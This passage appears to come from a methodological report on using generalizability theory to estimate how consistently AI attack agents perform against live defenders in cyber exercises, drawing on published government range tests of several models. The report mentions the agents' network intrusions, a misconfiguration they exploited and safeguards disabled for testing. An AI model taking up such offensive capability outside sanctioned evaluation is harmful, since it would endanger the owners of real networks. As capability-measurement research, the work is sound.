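All these counts assume that matches in the same cell differ only by chance, which is doubtful with live defenders. A team that has defended a network once knows which machines matter and where the attack came in. It may have written new alert rules or assigned someone to watch a particular server. By the fourth match of the week, its members may also be tired.

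The tools can also change during an exercise. At Defence Cyber Marvel 2026, a British-led military exercise, teams used protection software from the company Elastic. According to Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, the company first limited the software to raising alerts, because automatic blocking would have spoiled the exercise for the attackers. Towards the end, when the attackers were well established, teams could use the software's full capability, so an attack run on Monday and repeated on the last day would have met a different defence.

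Learning distorts the variance estimates as well as the average. In an invented example, every team holds the agent to a score .20 lower in the second match than in the first. If an analyst estimates rerun noise as half the squared difference between the two matches, the drop adds .20²/2 = .020, raising the estimate from its true value of .036 to .056. The organisers would conclude that chance plays a large part and buy more reruns, but each rerun against a team that keeps learning would lower the agent's average further. Even with two matches, the average is .10 below what the agent would score against teams new to the attack. Tiredness would raise the agent's scores instead. If the two effects balanced, the scores would show no trend, even though the teams had become both more tired and more familiar with the attack.

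Using several agents makes the problem worse. The pilot suggested earlier, with three agents, four teams, two networks and two matches per cell, has 48 matches. Each team would play 12, six on each network, which would take 12 working days at one match a day. By the end, the teams would know both networks thoroughly.

If Agent A always goes first and Agent B always second, B faces defenders who have already learned from A, which makes A look better than it is by comparison. Letting B go first for half the teams removes most of this bias, but not all of it if defenders learn more from one agent than from the other. Suppose A is noisy and exposes the network's weak points, which lowers the next attacker's score by .20, while B is stealthier and lowers it by only .10. Averaged over both orders, A loses .05 and B loses .10, so A gets an undeserved advantage of .05 because the defenders learned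 more from it. Comparing the agents only on each team's first match avoids this, but it discards half the data and means that the agents face different teams.

### Reducing the effects of learning

The cheapest remedy is to rotate the order of scenarios across teams. The table below shows which scenario each team meets on each day of the crossed layout with one match per cell.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
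|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 3 |
| Team 2 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 1 | Scenario 4 |
| Team 3 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 1 |
| Team 4 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 1 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 2 |

Every scenario appears once on each day, which balances the effect of experience. Each scenario also comes immediately after every other scenario once, which spreads out any advantage from having just defended a similar network. The organisers could use the same pattern for four agents on one network. Rotation requires no extra matches, but the engineers must have all four networks ready on the first day and keep them running side by side. Rotation also rules out a story that continues from one network to the next.

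Rotation balances the effects of learning but leaves them in the data. To remove them, the analyst can add a term for match order, estimate how scores change from day to day, and adjust every score to the level of a first match. Estimating a separate effect for each of the four days uses three of the nine degrees of freedom that the interaction and rerun noise share in this layout. A steady trend uses only one, but it assumes that teams learn the same amount between matches, and they probably learn more between their first and second than between their third and fourth. The adjustment fails if every team meets the networks in the same order, because the effects of day and network then can't be separated.

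In the rotated, partly crossed schedule, a term for playing order can be impossible to separate from the interaction between teams and scenarios. Suppose Team 1 plays Scenario 1 and then 2, Team 2 plays 2 and then 3, and so on round to Team 4, which plays 4 and then 1. The total used to test for interaction is then exactly the sum of the teams' first results minus the sum of their second results. If the teams improve between scenarios, their improvement will look like an interaction. The organisers would need to give each team a third scenario to estimate both. Stanford AIMS Lab warns more generally that each added term reduces precision, and recommends judging a term by whether it changes the conclusion of interest.

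Equivalent network variants reduce what a team can carry over from one match to the next. Engineers can change the machine names, addresses and passwords and move the planted weakness, while keeping the number and difficulty of the steps the same. Each variant takes engineering time, and no two will be exactly equally hard. Any difference in difficulty will inflate the estimate of rerun noise. Engineers can cheaply find obviously mismatched variants by running the agent against each one with no defenders. Variants don't stop a team from using what it has learned about the agent's habits.

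The organisers can also withhold feedback until a team has played its last match. This requires no extra matches, but it delays the part of the exercise that teams may value most. Sandra Murphy of the Irish Defence Forces told The Irish Times that her teams have no other chance to see such attacks, short of a real emergency. Organisers who want teams to return next year will probably have to promise a full debriefing at the end. Even without a debriefing, teams will remember what they saw for themselves.

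Training teams beforehand may reduce how much they learn during the exercise from getting used to unfamiliar tools. MINDEF (2024) gave participants six days of hands-on instruction before Singapore's 2024 exercise. But the results then apply to teams with similar preparation, so the organisers should include that preparation in their definition of the universe.

### Hidden facets

A hidden facet is a condition that affects the scores but has no term in the model. Its variance goes into the last term of the equation if it varies haphazardly from match to match, or into a named facet's term if it changes together with that facet.

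Network congestion, staffing and news about fresh vulnerabilities, for example, may differ between exercise days. These differences inflate the team component if each team plays all its matches on its own day, and the scenario component if all teams meet Scenario 1 on Monday and Scenario 2 on Tuesday. Rotation helps, as it does with learning, but if every team plays its second match on Tuesday, the order term can't separate the effect of playing a second match from the effect of Tuesday itself.

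Scoring staff matter most when the score requires judgement, as it does for a partly completed attack or the quality of an incident report. If one person scores all of Team 1's matches and another scores all of Team 2's, a difference in strictness looks like a difference between teams. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a judge who marks everyone generously inflates the scores but doesn't change the ranking. In a cyber trial, this holds only if that judge scores all the agents. Organisers can address differences between scorers by keeping full recordings and having two people independently score the same sample, which takes staff time but no further matches.

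The agent's scaffold is harder to deal with. An organiser who tests one model with one scaffold has effectively fixed the scaffold, so a claim about the model in general would require testing it with several. Testing three scaffolds on every team and scenario would triple the number of matches. Before inviting any defenders, organisers can use undefended networks to check whether the scaffolds differ greatly.

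A provider can change the model version without the organisers' involvement. Stanford AIMS Lab lists version drift in a provider's interface among the sources of inconsistent results. If the provider updates the model on Tuesday night, an analyst may attribute Wednesday's results to tired defenders rather than a better attacker. The organisers should ask the provider to keep one version available throughout the exercise, and should record the version used in every match. They could also have the agent attack the same undefended network each morning. A sudden change in those results could mean the model had changed, although a few runs would reveal only a large difference.

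### What Defence Cyber Marvel 2026 could accommodate

Defence Cyber Marvel gives an idea of how much of this a large exercise could accommodate. Its attackers in 2026 were human teams, but the timetable is still informative. The UK Government's *UK to lead multinational cyber defence exercise from Singapore* (2026) announced more than 2,500 participants from 29 countries, in 36 teams. Rahmat's *Singapore hosts UK-led cyber-defence exercise for first time* (2026) also gives 36, while ArmyInform's *UAF team took second place at international cyber exercises in Singapore* (2026) gives 38 and Garside gives both 39 and 40. The organisers' figure of 36 seems the best one to use.

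The exercise ran from 9 to 13 February, and MINDEF's *Singapore’s Digital and Intelligence Service Participates in Multilateral Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026) notes that participants joined either in Singapore or remotely. Royal Corps of Signals' *Cyber warfare is not a future risk, but a present reality* (2026) adds that a team typically had around 20 people, generally ten from each of two units, with experienced soldiers alongside others fresh from training. An eight-hour match would therefore take about 160 person-hours per team. Joint teams also create a small nesting problem. The 21 Signal Regiment came second together with a Ukrainian team, and nobody can tell from one joint result how much each partner contributed.

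The daily sequence comes from Garside, whose company supplied the monitoring software. Every team began with the network of a deployed military force and received a second, host-nation network on the second day. This is close to a crossed layout, but all the teams received the networks in the same order and had to divide their attention after the second was added. A difference between results on the two networks could therefore also reflect the change in day or workload.

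Five days leave room for about four full-day matches per team and a day to get used to the range. The four matches could be split into two on each of two networks or one on each of four, but a pilot with 12 matches per team would not fit. An AI attacker would make parallel matches easier, since organisers can run many copies of the same agent at once, whereas human attacking teams differ in skill.

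The most practical layout is probably to put every team on both networks, one at a time, with half the teams starting on each. That would take two days, but it could not separate the interaction between team and network from rerun noise. On the third and fourth days, a randomly chosen group of teams could play again on equivalent variants of the networks, which would give a rough estimate of rerun noise without all 36 teams having to play again. Elastic opened the second network to every team by changing one setting, so letting half of them in a day earlier should not take much technical work.

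Rewriting the storylines might be harder. The UK Government describes several in which escalating pressure leads teams to make different decisions, and a team can't sensibly fight the last day of a crisis before the first. The organisers could keep the escalation within each match, or hold the scored matches early in the week and run the continuous story afterwards. They would also have to give teams the same defensive tools in every scored match and save the stronger protection for the end.

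## Estimating the variance components from a small pilot

Suppose the organisers choose a crossed pilot in which four teams each defend three scenarios against one agent, with two matches for every combination of team and scenario. That makes 24 matches, six for each team. If each team plays one full-day match a day, the pilot would not fit in a five-day exercise, yet 24 matches are still very little data for estimating variances.

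### From mean squares to variance components

The standard method starts with mean squares, which measure how much a set of averages varies, on the scale of a single match. To get the mean square for teams, the analyst averages the agent's six scores against each team. Suppose these averages are .18, .42, .44 and .56. Their mean is .40, and their squared distances from it add up to .0760. Four teams provide three independent comparisons, or degrees of freedom, so the analyst divides by 3 to get a variance of .0253. Each average is based on six matches, so the analyst multiplies the variance by 6 to get a mean square of .152.

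The variance of .0253 includes more than the team component. The averages would differ even if all four teams were equally strong, because each contains some rerun noise and some of the team's particular fit with the three networks. The invented one-agent components were .016 for teams, .028 for scenarios, .010 for team by scenario and .036 for reruns. With these values, the averages should have a variance of .016 + .010/3 + .036/6 = .0253, which is more than 50% larger than the team component. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem with AI models' estimated abilities, which vary more than the true abilities because each estimate contains its own error. Subtracting the part of the variance that comes from error corrects the estimate.

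The analyst calculates the other mean squares similarly. For scenarios, the analyst compares the three scenario averages. The interaction mean square uses the difference between each cell's average and the value expected from its team and scenario averages, and the rerun mean square uses the difference between each match's score and its cell's average. In the table below, d, s and ds include their interactions with the agent, because only one agent takes part.

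| Source | Degrees of freedom | Average content of the mean square | Value with the invented components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 3 | r + 2ds + 6d | .036 + .020 + .096 = .152 |
| Scenario | 2 | r + 2ds + 8s | .036 + .020 + .224 = .280 |
| Team by scenario | 6 | r + 2ds | .036 + .020 = .056 |
| Rerun | 12 | r | .036 |

The multipliers are numbers of matches: two per cell, six per team and eight per scenario. An analyst who has the four mean squares can work back to the components, starting from the bottom row:

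Rerun = .036

Team by scenario = (.056 − .036)/2 = .010

Scenario = (.280 − .056)/8 = .028

Team = (.152 − .056)/6 = .016

Free software can do this arithmetic. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026) contains a Python function written for AI models that answer benchmark questions in repeated trials. An analyst could enter teams as the models and scenarios as the questions. The function stops with an error if any cell is empty, so an organiser who lost both matches in one cell to a server failure would need another method.

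### How imprecise the estimates are

The calculation recovered the components exactly because it used the expected mean squares. In a real pilot, each mean square would differ from its expected value by chance, and could differ greatly with few degrees of freedom. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for an expected mean square runs from about 0.32 to 13.9 times the observed value with 3 degrees of freedom, and from about 0.51 to 2.7 times with 12.

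| Source | 95% interval for the mean square, as a multiple of the observed value | Component (invented) | Standard error of its estimate | Chance of a negative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 0.32 to 13.9 | .016 | .021 | 22% |
| Scenario | 0.27 to 39.5 | .028 | .035 | 18% |
| Team by scenario | 0.42 to 4.8 | .010 | .018 | 30% |
| Rerun | 0.51 to 2.7 | .036 | .015 | None |

The pilot gives a usable estimate of rerun noise, with an interval from about .019 to .098, but almost no information about teams. The interval for the team mean square runs from .049 to 2.1. Subtracting .056 and dividing by 6 gives an interval for the team component from below zero to .34. A score between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above .25, so this interval excludes hardly any possible value. This rough calculation also ignores the uncertainty in the .056.

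Shavelson and Webb call estimated variance components the "Achilles heel" of generalizability theory, though they add that every theory based on sampling has the same weakness. To explain why some components are estimated less precisely than others, they use formulas from Smith's (1978) simulation study, *Sampling Errors of Variance Components in Small Sample Multifacet Generalizability Studies*. The sampling error of the rerun estimate depends only on rerun noise. The team estimate is the difference between two mean squares, so it includes the errors of both. Each additional facet adds interactions, which make the estimates of the main components even less stable.

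More matches help little if they involve the same teams. With the invented components, going from two matches per cell to four would only reduce the standard error of the team estimate from .021 to .019. Using the same 24 extra matches to add four new teams would reduce it to .014 and lower the chance of a negative estimate from 22% to 9%. To get the standard error to half the size of the team component, the organisers would need 23 teams and 138 matches. Few organisers will ever run a pilot that large, so most should expect to combine their own estimate with evidence from other exercises.

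All these figures assume normally distributed scores. Brennan, Harris and Hanson (1987), in *The Bootstrap and Other Procedures for Examining the Variability of Estimated Variance*, used simulations to test how much this matters, drawing repeated samples of 200 people answering 20 questions. With normal data, the usual 80% intervals contained the true component in 80% to 82% of samples. With right-or-wrong answers from a professional licensing test, the formula's estimate of the standard error of the residual component never exceeded .0052 in 1,000 samples, although the true figure was .0118. A likely reason is that the noise in a right-or-wrong answer depends on how hard the question is, so a different set of 20 questions changes the amount of noise as well as the average score. Networks also differ in difficulty, so an organiser who scores matches as successes or failures should treat even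 the interval for rerun noise as too narrow.

Brennan and colleagues also tested two methods that don't assume a normal distribution. The jackknife, which repeats the analysis with one person or question left out at a time, gave standard errors that were accurate on average but varied a good deal between samples. The bootstrap repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data, and no single way of resampling worked for every component. When they resampled people but not questions, the standard error for questions was much too low. The AIMS Foundations software resamples this way, so if teams are entered as its subjects, its interval for scenario variance will probably be too narrow. Four teams are also too few for any resampling method to work well. With the bootstrap, for example, one resample in 64 would consist of the same team four times.

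### What to do with a negative estimate

The subtraction can give a negative estimate, even though a variance can't be negative. If the team mean square happens to be .040 and the others equal their expected values, the team estimate is (.040 − .056)/6 = −.003. With the invented components, about one pilot in five would produce a negative team estimate even though the teams differ.

The SAS statistics software manual, in *Negative Variance Component Estimates*, lists ordinary variability and outliers among the causes of negative estimates. Shavelson and Webb also list using the wrong model. For example, if each team has a fixed amount of overtime for all its matches, doing well in one could leave it short-staffed in the next. Its results would then offset one another, and the teams' averages would be closer together than chance alone would make them. The model can't represent this offsetting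 because it assumes that a team's results, if related, resemble one another.

The simplest convention is to replace the negative estimate with zero, and NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025) notes that analysts often do so in D-studies. Cronbach and colleagues (1972) suggested also using that zero in any later equation that contains the component. Shavelson and Webb point out that this biases the estimates, because it raises the negative ones and leaves the rest unchanged. The bias is small in the invented pilot, where the average team estimate over many pilots would rise from .016 to about .017. A much larger risk is that an organiser with a single pilot takes the zero literally, concludes that all teams are alike and stops recruiting new ones. The analyst should publish the negative estimate and its standard error next to the zero.

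Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) is an alternative to the subtraction method. Maximum likelihood finds the variance components that would make the observed scores most probable, usually assuming normal distributions. Ordinary maximum likelihood treats the estimated average as the true one, which makes the variance estimates too small, much as dividing by 4 instead of 3 would in the calculation for teams. REML corrects this by using only the differences between scores, which don't depend on the average. In a complete, balanced pilot, it gives the same estimates as the mean squares, as long as none of them is negative. It also works when some matches are missing, as they often will be in a live exercise.

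Thompson (1962), in *The Problem of Negative Estimates of Variance Components*, proposed a restricted likelihood method to avoid negative estimates. The REML procedure in SAS also constrains them to zero. Setting one component to zero changes other estimates. With a team mean square of .040, REML would attribute the variation between teams to the team-by-scenario interaction and rerun noise. It would combine the team and team-by-scenario mean squares into (3 × .040 + 6 × .056)/9 = .051, so the team-by-scenario estimate would fall from .010 to .007. REML avoids the negative estimate that subtraction gives, but its zero is no better as evidence that teams are alike.

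Bayesian estimation starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of a variance component is before the pilot. The analyst combines the prior with the pilot data to get an updated distribution, called the posterior. A prior that excludes negative variances prevents negative estimates, and the posterior's width shows how much uncertainty remains.

A negative estimate is weak evidence that the teams do not differ, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the team component can only be zero or .016, and the team-by-scenario mean square is known to average .056. A team mean square of .040 is then about 2.3 times as probable if the component is zero as if it is .016. An organiser who had thought the teams nine times as likely to differ as not should still think them about four times as likely to differ. A table of REML estimates would show the same result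 only as .000.

With few conditions, though, the prior can determine the answer. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied several estimation methods to nearly 30,000 runs by AI agents on nine benchmarks. One of these, AssistantBench, had results from 18 models but only two scaffolds. The researchers attributed none of the variance to scaffolds with REML, but 38% with a Bayesian analysis of the same pass-or-fail scores. The prior probably explains much of the gap. Its scale was 2.5 for each standard deviation, but a standard deviation can't exceed 0.5 when scores lie between 0 and 1. The prior was more suitable for their main analysis, which used a different scale. For a cyber pilot with four teams, the analyst should choose a prior that fits the score and show how the results change under another reasonable one.

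### Choosing the score

The organisers have to choose the score before the pilot, because the variance components for one score do not apply to another. Three candidates are success or failure, the number of steps completed and the time to detection.

A success-or-failure score is the easiest to explain and often the closest to the sponsor's decision. It also discards the most information, because an agent that came within one step of the objective gets the same zero as one that never left its starting machine.

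Counting steps captures that difference, but treats all steps as equal. Getting from step 3 to step 4 may need only a routine scan, while step 5 may require an administrator's password. Rating scales have the same problem, and Stanford AIMS Lab considers it usually defensible to treat a rating as an ordinary number if the scale has at least five roughly evenly spaced categories. For more uneven scales, it describes a model that estimates where the boundaries between categories lie. A step count also needs to mean the same thing on every network. If one attack has 8 steps and another has 30, scoring the share completed puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, but completing half the steps may still represent different progress on each.

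Time to detection measures how long the agent stays unnoticed. Teams would probably account for more of the variance in this score than in the others, because detection is their job. Many detections are likely to come in the first hour and a few near the end of the day, and taking logarithms would prevent the longest times from dominating the estimates. Entering the full eight hours for an undetected attack would understate how stealthy the agent was, so the analyst should apply a method for censored data, using only the fact that the time was longer than eight hours. An agent that gives up early may also go undetected, so the organisers should report this score together with one for the attack's progress.

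### Two explanations for a 30% success rate

If the organisers record only successes and failures, the overall success rate determines the total variance but not where it comes from. With a 30% success rate, the variance of a single match is .30 × .70 = .21. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that such a total is always the sum of the variance of the success probability between cells and the average noise within cells. The noise in a cell with success probability p is p(1 − p).

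An overall success rate of 30% gives a total variance of .21 in success or failure, but doesn't determine how much of that variance is rerun noise. If the agent has a 30% chance of success in every cell, all of the .21 is rerun noise. If it is certain to succeed in 30% of the cells and certain to fail in the rest, rerunning a cell always gives the same result, so all of the .21 is variance between cells.

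The two cases call for opposite spending, as in the earlier example of an agent that beat three of ten teams. Suppose a pilot has 12 cells with two matches each. If the agent had a 30% chance of success in every cell, the standard error of its success rate would be .094, and doubling the reruns would reduce it to .066. If the agent instead always succeeded in some cells and always failed in the others, with outcomes unrelated from one cell to the next, the standard error would be .13 however many reruns the organisers bought.

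Running two matches per cell can distinguish these extremes. If the outcome in each cell were certain, the two matches would always have the same result. If the chance of success were 30% in every cell, the two results would differ 42% of the time, so about five of the 12 cells should contain one success and one failure, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 700.

Most real cases will lie in between, where the pilot is much less informative. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of success in half the cells and a 50% chance in the other half. The overall rate is again 30%, and the variance is .04 between cells and .17 from reruns. On average, four cells would contain both a success and a failure, compared with five when the chance is 30% in every cell. Chance alone would often change the count by one or two, so the pilot could not distinguish the two cases.

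### The probability scale and the log-odds scale

So far, the calculations have used the probability scale, on which going from 5% to 15% is the same change as going from 45% to 55%. Many statistical programs analyse successes and failures on the log-odds scale instead. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. They are 0 for a success rate of 50% and about −2.9 for a success rate of 5%.

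A given change in log-odds changes the probability more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Suppose that facing the weaker of two teams raises the agent's log-odds of success by 1 on every network. Its success rate would rise from 50% to 73% on one network and from 5% to 12.5% on a harder one. The difference between the teams in log-odds is the same on both networks, so there is no interaction between team and network on that scale. On the probability scale, an analyst would find an interaction, because the gap is 23 percentage points on the first network and 7.5 on the second.

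Rerun noise also differs between the two scales. On the probability scale it is the average of p(1 − p), so it is small when the agent nearly always fails. On the log-odds scale, analysts usually set the noise variance of a single match to π²/3, or about 3.29, whatever the success rate. The choice of scale can therefore change the variance shares substantially. If the agent has a 1% chance of success in half the cells and an 11% chance in the others, differences between cells account for 4% of the variance on the probability scale and 32% on the log-odds scale.

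Hardy and colleagues found similar gaps in real data. On the programming benchmark SciCode, where every model scored below 10%, differences between tasks accounted for 24% of the variance and the residual for 58% in a REML analysis of the raw scores. In a logistic model, which works in log-odds, tasks accounted for 77% and the residual for 15%. Across all nine benchmarks, the residual share was 46% on the raw scores and 24% in the logistic model.

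Hardy and colleagues conclude that linear analyses of pass-or-fail results systematically understate the share of variance due to named sources such as tasks and models. That conclusion depends on using the log-odds scale. An organiser who will report a success rate needs the variance on the probability scale, where the larger residual is real noise that only more matches will average out. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the variance split on the probability scale is exact as long as the conditions are sampled independently, without assuming normal distributions. Hardy and colleagues also consider the observed scale easier to interpret when the level of a score matters.

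The variance components should be on the probability scale when they are used to calculate the standard error of a success rate. Log-odds are more useful when the planned exercise involves a stronger or weaker agent than the pilot did, because a team's effect is more likely to stay similar on that scale. The analyst can estimate the components in log-odds, shift the average to the level expected of the new agent, simulate many cells and convert each to a probability. The analyst can then use the variance of those probabilities in the error formula. Using the log-odds components directly would give a standard error in log-odds, which few sponsors could interpret.

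### Scores near the floor and the ceiling

If the agent fails in all 24 matches, every mean square is zero, so the estimated variance components and the standard error are zero too, as if the agent's success rate were known exactly. Even if the matches were independent, the conventional one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 12%, and it should be higher with only three networks. Using the log-odds scale does not solve the problem, because a success rate of zero corresponds to log-odds of minus infinity. A likelihood method therefore has no finite estimate of the average, and a Bayesian estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

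Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same loss of information at the top of the scale. Once an AI model's ability exceeds the difficulty of every item in a benchmark, further answers add almost no information about that ability, even if the benchmark separates weaker models well and has high overall reliability.

A pilot in which the agent rarely succeeds can also mislead organisers who are planning for a stronger agent. Suppose the agent with a 1% chance of success in half the cells and an 11% chance in the others is replaced by one whose log-odds are 3 higher in every cell. The new agent would succeed in about 17% and 71% of attempts. The variance between cells would rise from .0025 to .074, almost thirtyfold, even though the networks and defenders were the same. An organiser who used the old components would expect a much more precise result than the exercise would give.

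Scoring by steps usually helps when an agent never reaches the objective, because the agent may still get further on some networks than on others. It doesn't help when an agent completes every attack, since the agent then completes every step too, though time to detection may still vary. The organisers can also use cheap undefended runs to remove networks that are too hard or too easy, but the success rate then describes only networks of moderate difficulty.

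## How much results change between agent reruns and between scenarios

Organisers who can't afford a large pilot can look to undefended ranges, where further attempts are cheap, for evidence on how much an agent's results change between reruns. AISI has published results from repeated attempts by several agents on the same networks. There is less evidence on how much results differ between networks, and the largest variance study of AI agents used benchmarks without defenders.

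### Ten attempts on The Last Ones

The Last Ones is the simulated corporate network on which Claude Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has around 20 machines in four subnets, and the agent starts without a login and has to reach a protected database.

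If the score is success or failure, three successes in ten attempts imply a variance between reruns of .30 × .70 = .21. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later succeeded in two of ten attempts, which implies .16. With this much variance, ten attempts each are too few to show which agent is better. Even six successes against three wouldn't be enough, because two equally good agents with nine successes between them in twenty attempts would show a gap at least that large 37% of the time.

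The number of steps completed is more informative than the success rate. AISI reported that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or about 220 in total. The three complete attacks account for 96 of those, so the seven failures averaged just under 18 steps each, more than half of the 32 steps in a complete attack.

These figures also give a minimum for the rerun noise in the step score. If all seven failures had stopped at the same step, the variance between the ten attempts would be about 48 on the scale of steps, or .046 on the scale from 0 to 1. The failures probably stopped at different steps, which would make the variance larger. The invented variance components used so far include rerun noise of .036 for this kind of score, which is, if anything, low for an agent that sometimes finishes and sometimes gets stuck.

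The same calculation for GPT-5.5, which also averaged around 22 steps, gives a minimum of about .027. Mythos Preview had one more complete attack and its failed runs ended slightly earlier, but one lucky run could account for that difference.

With rerun noise of .046, the average of ten attempts has a standard error of about two steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in AISI's April test, averaged 16 steps, six fewer than Mythos Preview. That gap is hard to explain by rerun noise alone, although the gap may be larger or smaller on another network.

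All these values were measured at a single budget of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The Decoder reports that the averages of about 22 steps came from runs with 100 million tokens, and that performance kept improving as AISI allowed the agents more. An agent with a tenth of that budget would in effect face a different test. Exercise organisers should therefore give the agent the same budget in every match, or differences caused by the budget will look like rerun noise.

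### The same agent on a different network

AISI also tested Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a shorter range in which the attacker's target is an industrial control system. The model could not complete the attack. According to AISI, it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network. The result is therefore weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial systems, but it shows that success on one corporate network does not reliably predict success on another network that also begins with corporate machines.

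Two networks are too few to give a usable estimate of the scenario component. Success rates of .30 and 0 have a variance of .045, and subtracting about .01 for chance error in the first rate leaves roughly .03. But with one degree of freedom, the 95% interval for a mean square runs from a fifth of the observed value to about a thousand times that value. AISI also did not draw the two networks from a common pool, but built one to resemble a company and the other to resemble an industrial plant.

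In a capture-the-flag task, an agent has to break into one program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text that proves it succeeded. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks of this kind in April, compared with 30% of its attempts on The Last Ones and none on Cooling Tower. A long attack requires the agent to chain many such steps, so a lower success rate is expected. Organisers therefore can't reliably use success rates from isolated tasks to predict how an agent will do on a whole network or to estimate the scenario variance.

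AISI's comparison of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 does not establish an agent-by-scenario interaction, in which each agent would be better at a different kind of test. GPT-5.5 led on the expert tasks, by 71.4% to 68.6%, and Mythos Preview led on The Last Ones, by three successes to two. The first gap is within the statistical margin of error, as The Decoder notes, and the second is a difference of one run. Mythos Preview also scored more than four points lower on expert tasks in this comparison than in April, which could be due to changes in the tasks or settings, or to chance.

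### Identical outcomes on Zero Energy

AISI's later network, Zero Energy, produced no variation in success. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as a test of whether models can find and exploit a route through a company network where nobody had intentionally planted one. Security specialists had reviewed the design. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security, which quotes AISI's technical report.

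| Agent | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* says that GPT-6.2 Astra finished the attack in just over five hours. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this was the fastest run, at 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50, and that the median was about 15 hours. The median is the figure to plan with. Mathur also describes Zero Energy as a small and weakly defended company network with stronger controls added, but AISI uses "small, weakly defended" for The Last Ones and contrasts Zero Energy with it.

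The estimated rerun noise in success or failure is zero for all three agents, as it always is when the observed success rate is 0% or 100%, but the true noise may be substantial. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% (the one-sided 95% lower limit), which would mean rerun noise of .17. For GPT-6 Astra's eleven runs, the limit is 76%.

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an infrastructure problem cut short. Leaving it out is reasonable because the problem had nothing to do with the agent, but excluding such runs as a rule carries a small risk. A two-day run is more likely to hit a server failure than a five-hour run, so faults will remove slow runs more often than fast ones. If slow runs are also more likely to fail, the remaining runs will overstate the agent's performance. Exercise organisers should decide before the first match which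 faults justify discarding a result.

An organiser also can't use these results to estimate how much agents differ in general. They cover only one network, so the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models can't be separated from any particular aptitude for that network. Combining AISI's results on the two corporate networks doesn't solve this, because AISI tested no Anthropic model on Zero Energy. Success rates were higher on Zero Energy (100% for two agents) than on The Last Ones (30% and 20%), probably because the agents tested on Zero Energy were newer and stronger rather than because the network is easier.

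AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt. This is a good reason to screen networks with a few undefended runs instead of relying on expert judgement. Such runs cost little at these prices. A new network costs far more; Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure.

### What a dozen identical runs can't reveal

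A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This made the start easier than AISI had intended. Mathur quotes AISI's description of this starting point as "a position of assumed compromise", although the models still had no login.

In the variance model, this error is part of the scenario effect. It was the same in every run, so it added nothing to the differences between reruns, and more runs would not have removed it. AISI plans to correct it, and runs on the corrected network won't count as reruns of the earlier ones. AISI also plans to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which will make starting position a separate facet whose variance an analyst can estimate.

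Several other conditions were also constant. Help Net Security lists a Windows protection feature that AISI switched off for technical reasons, software updates from before September 2026, and the absence of the cloud services on which most organisations rely. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse and kept internet access off. Some of these conditions made the attack easier and others may have made it harder. AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do, since better scaffolding or a bigger budget could improve them. These conditions do not affect the estimate of rerun noise for the network as it stood, but they limit the universe of generalization to networks set up like this one.

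All twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs succeeded, but their run times varied. The fastest took about a third of the median time and cost less than a third of the median. A time limit would make success vary too. If the organisers allowed eight hours, the length of a working day, the fastest run would succeed, but at least half of the twelve would still be in progress. With the same agent and network, the success rate would fall from 100% to between 8% and 50%, and the rerun noise would rise from zero to between .08 and .25.

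A live trial always has a time limit, because participants can only stay for so long. Organisers who use published undefended results should therefore use the distribution of run times to recalculate the success rate at their own cut-off before they estimate rerun noise. The cut-off may change which agent looks noisy. GPT-6 Astra, with a median time of 42.6 hours, might fail nearly every eight-hour match and so appear highly consistent.

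### Evidence from benchmarks outside cyber security

The largest variance study of AI agents, by Hardy, Azam and colleagues, covers 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Most of the data came from the nine benchmarks described earlier, with 54 models, 13 scaffolds and tasks from web browsing to scientific programming. The study counts the same model with a different reasoning setting as a different model. Most of its analysis concerns how reliably a benchmark ranks models, so it uses relative error.

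Its best-known result is that adding tasks often doesn't help. Hardy and colleagues calculated that if a benchmark had unlimited tasks similar to its present ones but kept the same few scaffolds, the reliability of its model ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, would rise by at most 0.097. In the formula for relative error, with models, tasks and scaffolds in place of agents, scenarios and teams, adding tasks leaves the model-by-scaffold term unchanged. Only adding scaffolds would reduce it. Each of the nine main benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, so that term was often large.

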